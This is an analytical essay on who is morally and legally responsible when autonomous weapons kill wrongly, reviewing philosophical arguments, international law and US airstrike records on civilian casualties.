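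Another person's choice sometimes relieves us of responsibility. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs his neighbour, the buyer is to blame. But a general who orders a massacre is to blame for it even though his soldiers all chose to obey. Sparrow writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, since soldiers kill for the ends of a political community and not just for their own.

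Schieman gives the example of Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family. Before the murders, Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks that Green's superiors deserve blame for leaving him armed, and that their blame doesn't reduce Green's at all. He compares Green, who drew no meaningful distinction between fighters and civilians, to a capable weapon with no moral understanding.

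Green's superiors had plenty of warning, so the comparison works for a commander who has read bad test reports but not for one who looked for signs of trouble and found none. Schieman recognises that Sparrow would think it unfair to blame the second commander, and answers "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. But if blaming her is unfair, she isn't morally responsible, though the law might still make her liable.

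### Control over a risk

Himmelreich tries to show that the commander has control after all. In his own example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone wrongly classifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate. He offers a definition on which someone controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
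2. if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander doesn't control, in this sense, whether these soldiers die, because in many similar situations the same order would have left them alive. But she does control whether soldiers in this region run a risk of wrongful attack, because they run that risk if she launches the drone and don't if she keeps it on the ground. Himmelreich restricts the argument to commanders who had a real choice about whether to use the weapon.

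Himmelreich's definition of control is clear, and it refutes the claim that a commander has no relevant control. But such control is not enough for blame. Suppose a hotel guest switches on a lamp that, unknown to him, a terrorist has wired to a bomb. The bomb explodes if he presses the switch and doesn't if he leaves it alone, so by Himmelreich's definition he controls the explosion perfectly, yet he is innocent. Himmelreich sets the question of foresight aside and claims only that control partly explains why a commander is responsible.

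He also allows that a commander might be responsible only in the sense of being answerable, without being to blame. That claim is easier to defend, because the people she put at risk can always ask her why she did so.

### What the people behind the weapon can foresee

Swoboda, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), argues for holding programmers responsible because they control when and how a weapon learns and can predict what he calls its "non-local behaviour". This presumably means how it behaves in general, rather than on a particular occasion. For example, the programmers of a good chess program can predict that it will beat them even though they can't predict its next move.

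His point about learning is strong. A learning machine need not grow away from its makers as a child does, though Sparrow writes as if it must. Engineers can train software, test it and then freeze it, so that the weapon they deploy is the one they tested. If they let it keep changing in the field, they made that decision and can be asked to justify it.

Knowing that a weapon will sometimes cause harm is less useful when the harm is rare. Engineers might know that their software picks the wrong target about once in 1,000 missions without knowing which mission it will be. A wrongful death is unlikely in any single launch. But if the army flies 5,000 missions, it should expect about five wrong targets, and whoever approved the weapon for general use knew this. So the official who approves a type of weapon can often foresee wrongful deaths that the officer who launches one has good reason not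 to expect.

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels. He would attribute what an autonomous weapon does to its creators and to its military and civilian superiors. This division helps assign blame when one of them did something wrong. If they all did their jobs properly, it can't make any of them blameworthy, although each can still be asked about their own part.

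### The person who presses the button

Wood (2024) argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, one or more humans will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. No weapon is known to have deployed itself, and armies use orders and ranks to establish who is responsible.

The first half of this seems right. "Everything that follows" goes too far, because a decision can have consequences that nobody could have expected. If a drone crashes harmlessly in a field and a farmer dies swerving to avoid a souvenir hunter, the officer who launched the drone isn't responsible for the farmer's death.

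Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to explain why the decision to start a machine matters so much. He imagines a fully automatic car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it instead of stopping. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they were following a program that allowed them to adapt. The factory can't refuse to start when the button is pressed, the way a person can stay in bed when the alarm clock rings.

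Calderonio rejects Sparrow's comparison with parents. Children eventually leave their parents' care, but an AI system never leaves its users' care in this sense, because it can't act until someone activates it. So when a weapon kills the wrong person, he argues, the commander still had control, because she could have left it switched off. She also knew that an autonomous system might make mistakes, which Calderonio counts as foresight.

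Calderonio is right that the comparison with parents fails, but there is a simpler reason. Parents aren't to blame for what their grown children do wrong partly because the children can be blamed themselves. Sparrow's machines can't be blamed, so the comparison doesn't help us work out who, if anyone, is to blame when they act.

The fact that a commander pressed the button is not enough to show that she is responsible. Calderonio admits that putting all the responsibility for the redesigned car on the person who started the factory "may be too much", since that person could neither foresee nor control the redesign. He doesn't explain why the commander's position is different. She knows that the weapon might make mistakes, but only in the general way that anyone who lends a friend a car knows that cars sometimes crash. Someone who knows that the brakes are faulty is much more open to blame,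 because that knowledge gives him a reason not to lend the car. To blame a commander, we would want to show that she knew, or should have known, something comparable about her weapon.

### The risk and the death

Even if these replies show that the commander chose to launch, controlled the risk, and knew roughly how large it was, someone who agrees with Sparrow can still answer that choosing to run a risk is different from choosing this death. A human pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers looks at them and decides that they should die, while a commander who launches a machine decides only that a small chance of such a thing is acceptable. If the machine then kills surrendering soldiers, nobody has made the decision the pilot made, so nobody can be asked to defend it. Schieman's title refers to the soldier's missing share of the killing, though he thinks the commander can answer for it.

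The strength of this answer depends on whether the risk was reasonable. A drunk driver who kills a cyclist also chose only a risk and did not want to hit anyone, yet people blame him for the death as well as for the drinking. A commander who launches a weapon she has good reason to distrust is in the same position, even though she never chose the victims.

The case that nobody is responsible is much stronger when the risk was reasonable. Two commanders might launch identical aircraft for equally good military reasons, after identical tests with excellent results, and only one of the aircraft might bomb surrendering soldiers. The commanders made the same decision on the same evidence, so it would be strange to say that only one of them deserves blame. But the aircraft that bombed the soldiers did what would have been a war crime if a person had done it. Its commander's explanation for launching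 it may be complete and honest without including any reason for killing those soldiers.

So there is a real responsibility gap here if the premise is read narrowly, to cover only wrongful deaths. The gap is smaller than Sparrow suggests, because the commander remains answerable for the launch. But she could not tell the relatives what they most want to know, which is why anyone thought a man with his hands up should be killed, because the machine selected him as a target without any person making that judgment.

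### Everyone who fits the description

A commander who releases a weapon on every tank in an area is responsible for the death of each crew it kills, even though she didn't choose any particular crew. She did more than choose a risk to each of them, because she wanted the weapon to destroy whatever tanks it found, and her order succeeds each time it destroys one. If asked why a particular crew died, she can reply that they were fighting for the enemy in a tank, which was her reason for attacking all of them.

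Armies and historians already judge killing by category in this way. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War, chose which cities to bomb, not which individuals to kill. Robert McNamara, who planned the campaign for him, later recalled LeMay saying that if America had lost, they would all have been prosecuted as war criminals. Schieman remarks that he has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers. Most people would find it absurd to hold LeMay responsible for the policy but not for the deaths it caused.

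Drones reportedly killed soldiers at Bakhmut. If the report is true and the soldiers were fighting, whoever ordered the drones to attack everything in the area can answer for each death. The case therefore doesn't show that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible.

Responsibility for mistaken deaths is harder to assign, and these deaths don't all have the same cause. Sometimes the commander's description of the target is too broad. If she sets a weapon to destroy every moving vehicle and it destroys an ambulance, the weapon has followed its settings, and she is to blame for choosing a description that included ambulances.

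Surrendering soldiers may also fit a weapon's target description. A simple drone that attacks anything that looks like an enemy soldier will attack one with his hands up. It can't recognize surrender, so it doesn't decide to ignore his. An officer who sends it to a place where soldiers might give up should know this. Sparrow's case therefore turns out very differently with a simple machine, because the fault is in the description, which someone chose.

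The commander also decides when and where to use the weapon. The Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s, lay in the sea and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Schieman argues that the people who placed it were responsible for keeping it away from civilian ships as far as possible, and for making sure there was some reason to attack Soviet submarines. If a Captor had sunk one in peacetime, the navy would have been to blame even though the mine had worked perfectly.

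In the remaining cases, the software wrongly identifies the victim as fitting the description. For example, a tested program mistakes a tractor for a tank in an area that seemed empty of civilians, and the weapon kills the farmer driving it. The commander didn't order the farmer's death, even as one of a class, so here she chose only a risk. If the risk was reasonable, the death is an accident and not a responsibility gap, just as it would be if a careful soldier had made the same mistake.

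### A claimed proof that nobody can be responsible

A 2026 preprint attempts to replace this kind of argument with mathematics. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of humans and AI systems, no way of assigning responsibility to individual members can be legitimate. They treat responsibility for each type of outcome as a fixed total, to be divided among the members of the group, machines included. The division has to obey four rules:

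1. Only members who helped to cause the outcome get a share.
2. A member's share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
3. At least one member's share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to the whole.

The proof is about groups that contain a loop, in which humans and machines respond to each other's actions. Each machine's autonomy score is the product of two fractions. One is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among the machines in the loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint results with probability above 1 − *a*. By the second rule, no share can then be larger than 1 − *a*, so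 the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). If that is less than 1, which happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the fourth rule can't be met.

With three members and a score of 0.7, for example, nobody can have a share of more than 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Audits and oversight boards can't fix this unless they make the machines less autonomous.

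The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what a human would want and what the machine works out for itself, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern. The preprint's experiments on 3,000 groups were random simulations, which check that the model is consistent but not that it describes anything real. The worked examples come from medicine, finance and government, and none involves a weapon. The hospital in the first example has a score of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667.

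A weapon under command is unlikely to meet these conditions. The operators in the reported Bakhmut test couldn't respond to what the drones did, so there was no loop, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose instead that a commander watches the drone and sends it corrections, and it adapts to them. The loop now has two members, and the threshold is 0.5. The drone would exceed it only if its commander would disapprove of more than half of its actions. Nobody could launch such a weapon with a clear conscience, so it would be easy to say who was to blame. A weapon that did something unacceptable once in 1,000 actions would score no more than 0.001.

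The rules themselves also have a problem. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, killing the stranger. The chance of this was one in six, so under the second rule the man can have at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths belongs to no one, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. The preprint says that groups below the threshold can always satisfy the rules, but this result rests on its assertion that the members' foresight must add up to at least 1, which it doesn't here.

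The revolver example shows that a small chance of causing a death doesn't make someone only slightly to blame for it. Blame isn't a fixed total either, since blaming Steven Green's superiors leaves Green as guilty as before. Even when the four rules can be met, part of the total may go to a machine, and Sparrow would say that nobody bears that part. The theorem may be useful for other questions about automated systems, but it doesn't support the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible.

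### Which weapons leave nobody responsible

The claim that nobody is responsible is mostly false for weapons that search for a fixed kind of target. Someone chose the target description, the area and the time, and that person can be held responsible for the deaths she intended and for those caused by a bad description. She may not be to blame when well-tested software makes a mistake, but such a death is much like other accidents of war.

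Weapons that keep learning in the field may do things that no test could have revealed. Although this makes a particular death harder to foresee, it strengthens the case for blaming the people who allowed the learning, because they gave up their best evidence that the weapon was safe and would need a very good reason for doing so. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for banning weapons that leave humans out of the loop altogether, but accepts that some weapons with a human supervisor may be permissible under strict conditions. A supervisor who can stop an attack has more control than someone who can only start one, provided she notices in time that it is going wrong.

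The premise that nobody is responsible is true of Sparrow's bomber only under narrow conditions. The machine must understand enough to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. It must do this rarely and without warning, or its commander would be reckless to launch it. Its designers must have tested it well enough to have good reason to trust it. If all of these conditions hold, the soldiers die wrongfully and no human deserves the blame. The drones described at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia are not weapons of this sort.

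## Whether responsibility can be accepted in advance or assigned by law

Even if nobody is responsible for a death by the ordinary tests of control and foresight, a society could still try to make someone responsible. A person might agree beforehand to take the blame, or a law might specify who must answer for the death.

A colonel sends a drone to search a road behind enemy lines and destroy troop carriers. The drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and kills the driver and eleven children. The colonel had good reason to think the road was closed to civilians, and the software had passed thorough tests. This case is closer to an accident than to Sparrow's bomber, but the parents will still want an answer. In a second version of the case, the test report warned that the software sometimes confuses buses with troop carriers, and the colonel read the warning and launched the drone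 anyway.

### The blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his first premise and his reasons for excusing the programmers and the machine. They think he overlooked the option of a president or general accepting the blame in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check" because it leaves the amount of blame open but makes clear who will bear it.

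The signer would need no other connection to a particular killing, because people would create the connection by agreement, as English speakers made the word "chair" refer to chairs. Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating works the same way, but they think free and informed consent makes it fair. If someone were forced to sign, whoever forced them would be responsible instead. Soldiers who had to use the weapons could record their unwillingness. The signer would also get the credit when the machines behaved well.

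Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and say the army shouldn't use them if nobody will accept responsibility for them in advance. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept it. The answers would be a good test of how far officers trust the machines.

### A culprit or a volunteer

People can take on some obligations by agreeing to them. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan owes the bank money if he defaults, although she never borrowed any. But if she offers to go to prison for a burglary he committed, that doesn't make her guilty of it. Consent can make someone liable, and it can make them answerable, since they can promise to explain what happened, but it doesn't seem able to make them guilty.

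Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the president is connected to the killing because she allowed the army to use the drone. But then any blame she bears comes from that decision, and her signature adds nothing to it. If she had reason to distrust the drone, she is to blame whether or not she signed, and if she had every reason to trust it, signing doesn't make her decision any worse.

Some compare a president who signs for a machine to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what her officers do as part of the job. However, a captain trains and supervises her officers, so when one of them runs the ship aground, people reasonably suspect that she trained or supervised him badly. The officer is usually to blame as well. The president may have supervised the machine perfectly, and there is no officer to blame.

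The comparison with informed consent in medical research has a different problem. A patient who joins a trial accepts a risk to her own body. The president accepts a risk of punishment, while the risk of death falls on schoolchildren who did not consent. The president's consent weakens her own complaint if she goes to prison, but it has no bearing on the children's.

Champagne and Tonkens concede that victims may not always be satisfied when the signer loses her rank, pays a fine or goes to prison, but they think some fair retribution is better than none. Human Rights Watch (2015) says that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of knowing that a guilty party was condemned. Parents who learn that the president is in prison under the terms of her contract don't have that satisfaction. But it is worth something that she must face them and explain why she allowed the drones.

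### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think that responsibility which simply comes with an office is responsibility in name only. They want it to be "meaningful". *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) explains that this means it must fall fairly on people who played a key role in what happened, as individuals rather than as representatives of an organisation. These people must also accept any blame as a judgement on their own character.

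Taddeo and Blanchard propose that the people who design, develop and use a weapon take a "moral gambit". Knowing that the weapon may do something nobody predicted, they go ahead in the hope that it won't and accept responsibility if it does. Under the proposal, nobody is allowed to order them to take the gambit.

The proposal includes safeguards. Armies should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, and assess how predictable they are. Decision-makers should understand the weapon thoroughly and have access to records of how it was developed. They should justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits, and do what they can to prevent accidental deaths. There should also be regular ethical audits and a process for finding and correcting mistakes. These measures would probably do as much good as the gambit itself, because an officer who understands a weapon well would have to accept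 responsibility for fewer unexpected outcomes.

But Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They argue that with a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Even enemy soldiers, who may have given up their right not to be killed, are entitled to expect that whoever kills them intends to do so.

Taddeo and Blanchard define a weapon as lethal if its user intends to kill or permanently injure people. Troop carriers have soldiers in them, so nobody may take the gambit on the colonel's drone. If she had sent it to destroy empty lorries, it might have counted as non-lethal, and the people who took the gambit would be responsible for the children on the bus. It seems odd that the parents' claim should depend on what the drone was sent to destroy. Taddeo and Blanchard would presumably answer that the colonel was wrong to launch a lethal drone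 at all. That may be right, but it makes their proposal a reason to ban such weapons, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for the harm they cause.

### Whether armies would enforce it

Chomanski accepts the restriction to non-lethal weapons for the sake of argument, and asks what would happen to Jay, an imaginary official who took the gambit and lost. He thinks Jay should face some consequence, even if only to his career or reputation, but doubts that Jay would. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake but punished nobody.

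Chomanski puts this down to incentives. He quotes a 2014 report by Amnesty International, which found that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts of what they did, and that a commanding officer can veto any prosecution. He argues that voters and politicians know too little about foreign policy to press for more accountability, and that few journalists cover the Pentagon full-time.

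He also worries that if the army did enforce the gambit, officers might become too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the American drug regulator was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who reasoned the same way might leave a safe weapon unused and instead send soldiers, who would kill more civilians.

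Chomanski's evidence that armies are lenient is fairly good, though it comes from only one country. His evidence for excessive caution comes mostly from drug approval and from United Nations peacekeepers, who rarely use force to protect civilians even when they have permission, and he admits that armies may tolerate more risk than drug regulators. Neither leniency nor excessive caution shows that Jay isn't responsible. If he took the gambit and kept his job, his case would be an enforcement gap, and the generals who let him off could also let off an officer who was guilty in the ordinary way.

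### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The law can hold people responsible whether or not they have agreed to be. Its most serious way of doing so is to convict them of a war crime, which requires a prosecutor to prove something about their state of mind. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, warns that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village, without any person having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can be criminally liable in that case, and that nobody should be.

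Whether recklessness is enough depends on the crime and the court. Crootof says that most legal systems require war crimes to be "willful", which can include recklessness. Zamani writes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the International Criminal Court is stricter. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the court, requires both intent and knowledge. In the Katanga case, the judges declined to extend the article to people who merely foresaw a risk and accepted it.

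*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on teams of soldiers and machines, describes a reckless person as one who can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person as one who doesn't consider the probable harm. The colonel who took every precaution was neither, but the one who read the warning about buses and launched anyway was reckless. A court that treats recklessness as enough for guilt could convict her. On Zamani's reading, the International Criminal Court could not, because she neither wanted to hit a bus nor knew that she would.

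Some lawyers want to change this. Zamani reports that Marta Bo would hold people liable for reckless reliance on opaque systems and for negligent supervision. The case for including recklessness is strong, because courts could then punish people who are at fault. But including it can close only enforcement gaps, where someone is at fault but the law can't punish them.

A law that punished only recklessness could also give officers a reason not to read test reports, since a colonel who didn't read one might be merely negligent and would be treated better than a colonel who did. Jonathan Kwik, whom Zamani also cites, recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders know how their weapons fail and not just that they might. This training would also make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

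Gabriel Hallevy, also covered in Zamani's survey, proposes holding some AI systems criminally liable, much as the law does with companies, if patterns in their code resemble criminal intent. Champagne and Tonkens point out that the comparison fails because a fine hurts a company by costing people money they would otherwise have had. If a court convicted the colonel's drone, only the army would be harmed, by losing the use of the drone.

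### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they didn't order. Zamani traces this rule to the trial in 1945 of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that:

- the accused was the superior of whoever committed the crimes;
- she knew or should have known about them; and
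- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

The rule covers people who merely failed to act, so it looks useful for autonomous weapons. Spadaro objects in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that it requires a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a person is different from controlling a weapon. A colonel controls her soldiers by giving orders they can understand and refuse, and by punishing them if they disobey, but she can't control a drone that way. The rule also makes a superior answer for somebody else's crime, and a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier hasn't committed one.

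The rule could still apply to the colonel's own superior. If she committed a crime by launching recklessly, and a general knew what she was about to do and let her, he might be liable. Command responsibility can therefore extend blame up the chain of command, as long as a person lower down is guilty.

Extending command responsibility to machines would also aggravate an existing complaint, mentioned by Spadaro in a University of Oxford (2023) lecture, that courts hold superiors responsible for the war crimes themselves when all the superiors did was fail to act. It would be simpler to create a new offence of launching an autonomous weapon without reasonable precautions. A colonel who ignored a warning would then be guilty of what she did, and the law would not have to treat the drone as a soldier.

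### What the state owes

A state can also be responsible for breaking the laws of war, and must then make reparations. But in *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that international law gives no individual remedy to civilians who lose their homes, health or relatives in a war. If the harm was lawful and unintended, nobody is liable for it, however many people died.

If the colonel ignored the warning, her state probably broke its duty to take precautions and owes reparations for the bus, but the parents have no claim of their own. If she took every precaution, the strike may well have been lawful, in which case the state owes nothing. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute in an interview, "You don't really have liability in war," but added that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product. The army that destroyed the bus might therefore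 get compensation for the faulty software, while the parents would get none.

Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories on which an intelligent weapon's actions might legally be its own. If judges adopted one, a state might try to deny that it had attacked the bus at all. Judges should reject that defence, since the state built or bought the drone and its officer sent it there.

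### War torts

Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, under which people who injure others have to compensate them. States would pay for the harm they did to civilians in war, without anyone having to prove fault. She argues that criminal law is for judging guilt, whereas tort law was designed for unintended injuries. In the 2015 draft of her first article, she compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which encouraged the growth of modern tort law.

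The parents of the children on the bus would have a claim whether or not the colonel had been careful. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims have no remedy when it isn't clear who the perpetrator was or how the decision to kill was made. With war torts, the parents would need to know only which state had sent the drone. That could still be difficult if the drone left no trace, and the state would have to have agreed beforehand to pay.

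Human Rights Watch argues that punishing individuals helps people avoid blaming a whole nation. War torts would make taxpayers who had never heard of the colonel pay for the bus, but that wouldn't amount to blaming them, since paying compensation doesn't mean admitting guilt. Each taxpayer would also lose very little. A more serious worry is that a rich state could treat the payments as part of the price of a convenient weapon. To get an explanation, the parents would also need a right to an investigation.

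### Imputed accountability

Reed's essay *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (*Ethics & International Affairs*) starts from the belief that people should be able to make other people answer for killings. She considers three ways to do this and finds all of them inadequate. Individuals can't account for everything an unpredictable weapon does. Professional scrutiny is unreliable because most states have no system for reviewing new weapons, though they have a legal duty to review them. Political pressure fails because many states prefer loose rules.

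Reed therefore wants a way to impute accountability, which means holding a person or institution accountable for a violation even if they didn't commit it themselves. The basis could be something they failed to do. If the colonel's state had never reviewed the drone, for example, it would make sense to hold the ministry that skipped the review accountable for the deaths. But Reed's essay gives no rule for choosing anyone else if the ministry had done the review.

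She admits that a credible mechanism would not be easy to achieve, and calls the prospects of accountability "vanishingly small". She identifies something the existing system lacks, but her proposal doesn't yet specify which body would impute responsibility or what would follow.

### Who would answer for the bus

| Device | Who answers | For what | To whom | Does anyone answer if everyone was careful? |
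|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | The president or general who signed | Whatever the drone does | The public, and whoever can punish the signer | Yes |
| Moral gambit | Nobody, because the drone is lethal | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| War crime requiring intent and knowledge | Anyone who meant to attack the bus and knew what it was | Attacking civilians | A criminal court | No |
| War crime including recklessness | The colonel, if she ignored the warning | Taking the risk | A criminal court | No |
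| Command responsibility | A general who knew the colonel was about to commit a crime | Failing to prevent it | A criminal court | No |
| State responsibility | The colonel's state, if it broke the law | The breach | The other state | Probably not |
| War torts | The colonel's state | The deaths | The families | Yes |
| Imputed accountability | A person or institution charged with the violation | Failures such as a missing weapons review | Not settled | Unclear |

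Only the blank check and war torts clearly cover cases where everyone was careful, and neither makes anyone guilty. If Sparrow's premise requires someone to blame, neither accepting responsibility in advance nor assigning it by law can meet that requirement.

### The charge of unfairness

One objection to assigned responsibility is that it punishes people for what they didn't control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver who has her car checked regularly and drives responsibly. If a wheel comes off without warning, she isn't to blame for the damage. For the same reason, Western criminal law tends not to punish people for such accidents.

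How serious the complaint is depends on what the person has to bear. Sending the careful colonel to prison would be unjust, because the court would be declaring her guilty when she isn't. A president who had volunteered to go in her place would have less to complain about, but the declaration would still be false. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that punishment should go only to people who deserve it. Losing a post is easier to justify, because a minister who resigns over a blunder in her department need not be guilty of anything, and she knew about the custom when she took the job. Making a state pay is even easier to justify, since it singles nobody out.

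*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the United States Naval Academy, uses such differences to divide responsibility. It separates criminal liability, civil liability, damage to a career and public disapproval, so a company might compensate the victims while the commander loses her chance of promotion. It would assign these by the rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the politician, the executive or the young lieutenant. Someone who might turn out to be the lieutenant wouldn't agree to rules that made the lieutenant answer for everything.

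This guards against the real danger that a careful soldier becomes what *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failure of a system he barely controlled. But even a fair procedure can't make the person it picks guilty, any more than a fair lottery can. The paper also imagines only people within the defence system choosing the rules. If they thought they might turn out to be the parents of a child on the bus, they would probably put an investigation and compensation ahead of any question about promotion.

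Cases in which everyone was careful may also be less common than they seem. The Naval Academy paper describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence what the military buys. The simulations include no civilians. If the army had used one to help choose the colonel's drone, the colonel might have done nothing wrong, but it would be fair to ask the simulation's designers why they had left civilians out.

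## The reply that no one answers for many wrongful deaths in war already

The colonel whose drone destroyed a school bus might never have to answer for it. People who make the existing-practice reply think this would be nothing new, because human pilots and gunners already kill civilians without anyone answering for it. Set out in full, their reply has four premises:

1. Wrongful deaths for which nobody answers already happen, in war and elsewhere.
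2. They are of the same kind as the unanswered deaths that autonomous weapons would cause.
3. People are right to tolerate them.
4. Autonomous weapons would not make them more common.

The reply depends on four claims, namely that no one answers for many wrongful deaths in war already, that these deaths are similar in kind to those the new weapons would cause, that people are right to tolerate them, and that the new weapons would not add many more. If the existing deaths were different in kind, they would set no precedent. If people were wrong to tolerate them, the deaths would be a reason to reform armies, not to give them new weapons. And someone who tolerates ten such deaths a year needn't tolerate a thousand.

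There is a lot of evidence about whether wrongful deaths already happen in war without anyone answering for them. But a death that no one answers for may be a blameless accident, a case of a responsibility gap or an enforcement gap, or the work of someone nobody can identify.

### A faulty missile and a mistaken tank

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, makes the reply on legal grounds in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He describes a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who launched it has committed no crime if he didn't suspect a fault. Nor has a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance that he honestly believes to be an enemy tank.

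Heller argues that an honest mistake rules out every state of mind that could make the attack a war crime, even recklessness. He accepts that the soldier would escape conviction even if he was grossly negligent in forming his belief. The soldier's commander would escape too, because no subordinate would have committed a crime. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

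Heller calls these cases accountability gaps because no court can convict anyone, but none of them is a responsibility gap. A missile malfunction is an accident, like a bridge collapse in a once-in-a-century storm, and so is the mistake of a soldier who took every reasonable care. If the grossly negligent soldier goes unpunished, that is an enforcement gap, because the ambulance crew's families could fairly blame him for firing without looking properly.

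The lawyer Marko Milanovic draws a similar line, as Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *“Mistakes” in War*. He thinks an honest mistake breaks the laws of war only if it is unreasonable, because attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. If the mistake is unreasonable, the soldier's state has broken the law, even if no prosecutor can charge the soldier.

### The Pentagon's files

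Heller's soldiers are imaginary, but some of the best evidence about real ones comes from the American-led air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. When the coalition learned of a strike that might have harmed civilians, its staff wrote a confidential assessment and usually published only a short summary, often a single sentence.

Azmat Khan, a New York Times reporter, began asking for the assessments in March 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request American government records. When they didn't arrive, she sued the Defense Department and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. By the time Khan (2021) published *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, the newspaper had 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering strikes from September 2014 to January 2018.

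Military reviewers called an allegation credible if the strike had more likely than not killed or injured civilians. They judged 216 of the 1,311 cases credible, or about one in six. None of the files records a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, though one mentions a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases, and the military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

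Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told the newspaper that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. That is fair for a careful mistake, but the reviewers were in a poor position to tell careful mistakes from careless ones. They visited the site of a strike in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it as well. Reviewers relied mostly on aerial video, some of it only seconds long. An analyst who recorded such video told Khan that officers who knew they had hit a bad target would often have the cameras pointed elsewhere.

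Khan visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. Where no journalist or aid group had already investigated, she found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. The difference was largest at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016, American special forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS staging areas there and reported 85 fighters killed. The military's investigators later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died, found no negligence and authorised no payments. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers, who had been sheltering in four houses. Survivors said some 200 people had walked to the houses every night for a month, with drones overhead for weeks.

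The reviewers also rejected some allegations that were true. In January 2017, a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians in their homes and left a nearby house used by ISIS fighters untouched. A reviewer watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and dismissed the claim. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper.

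The files can't prove that nobody was punished, since a superior could have reprimanded someone after the assessment was finished. But Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member who has been criminally convicted over such a mistake in U.S. counterterrorism campaigns.

### Accidents and avoidable mistakes

In more than half of the credible cases, someone entered the target area after the crew fired. In March 2017, operators in Mosul twice called off a strike because civilians appeared on their screens. When they did fire, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down a road near an ISIS mortar. It is hard to see what else the operators should have done.

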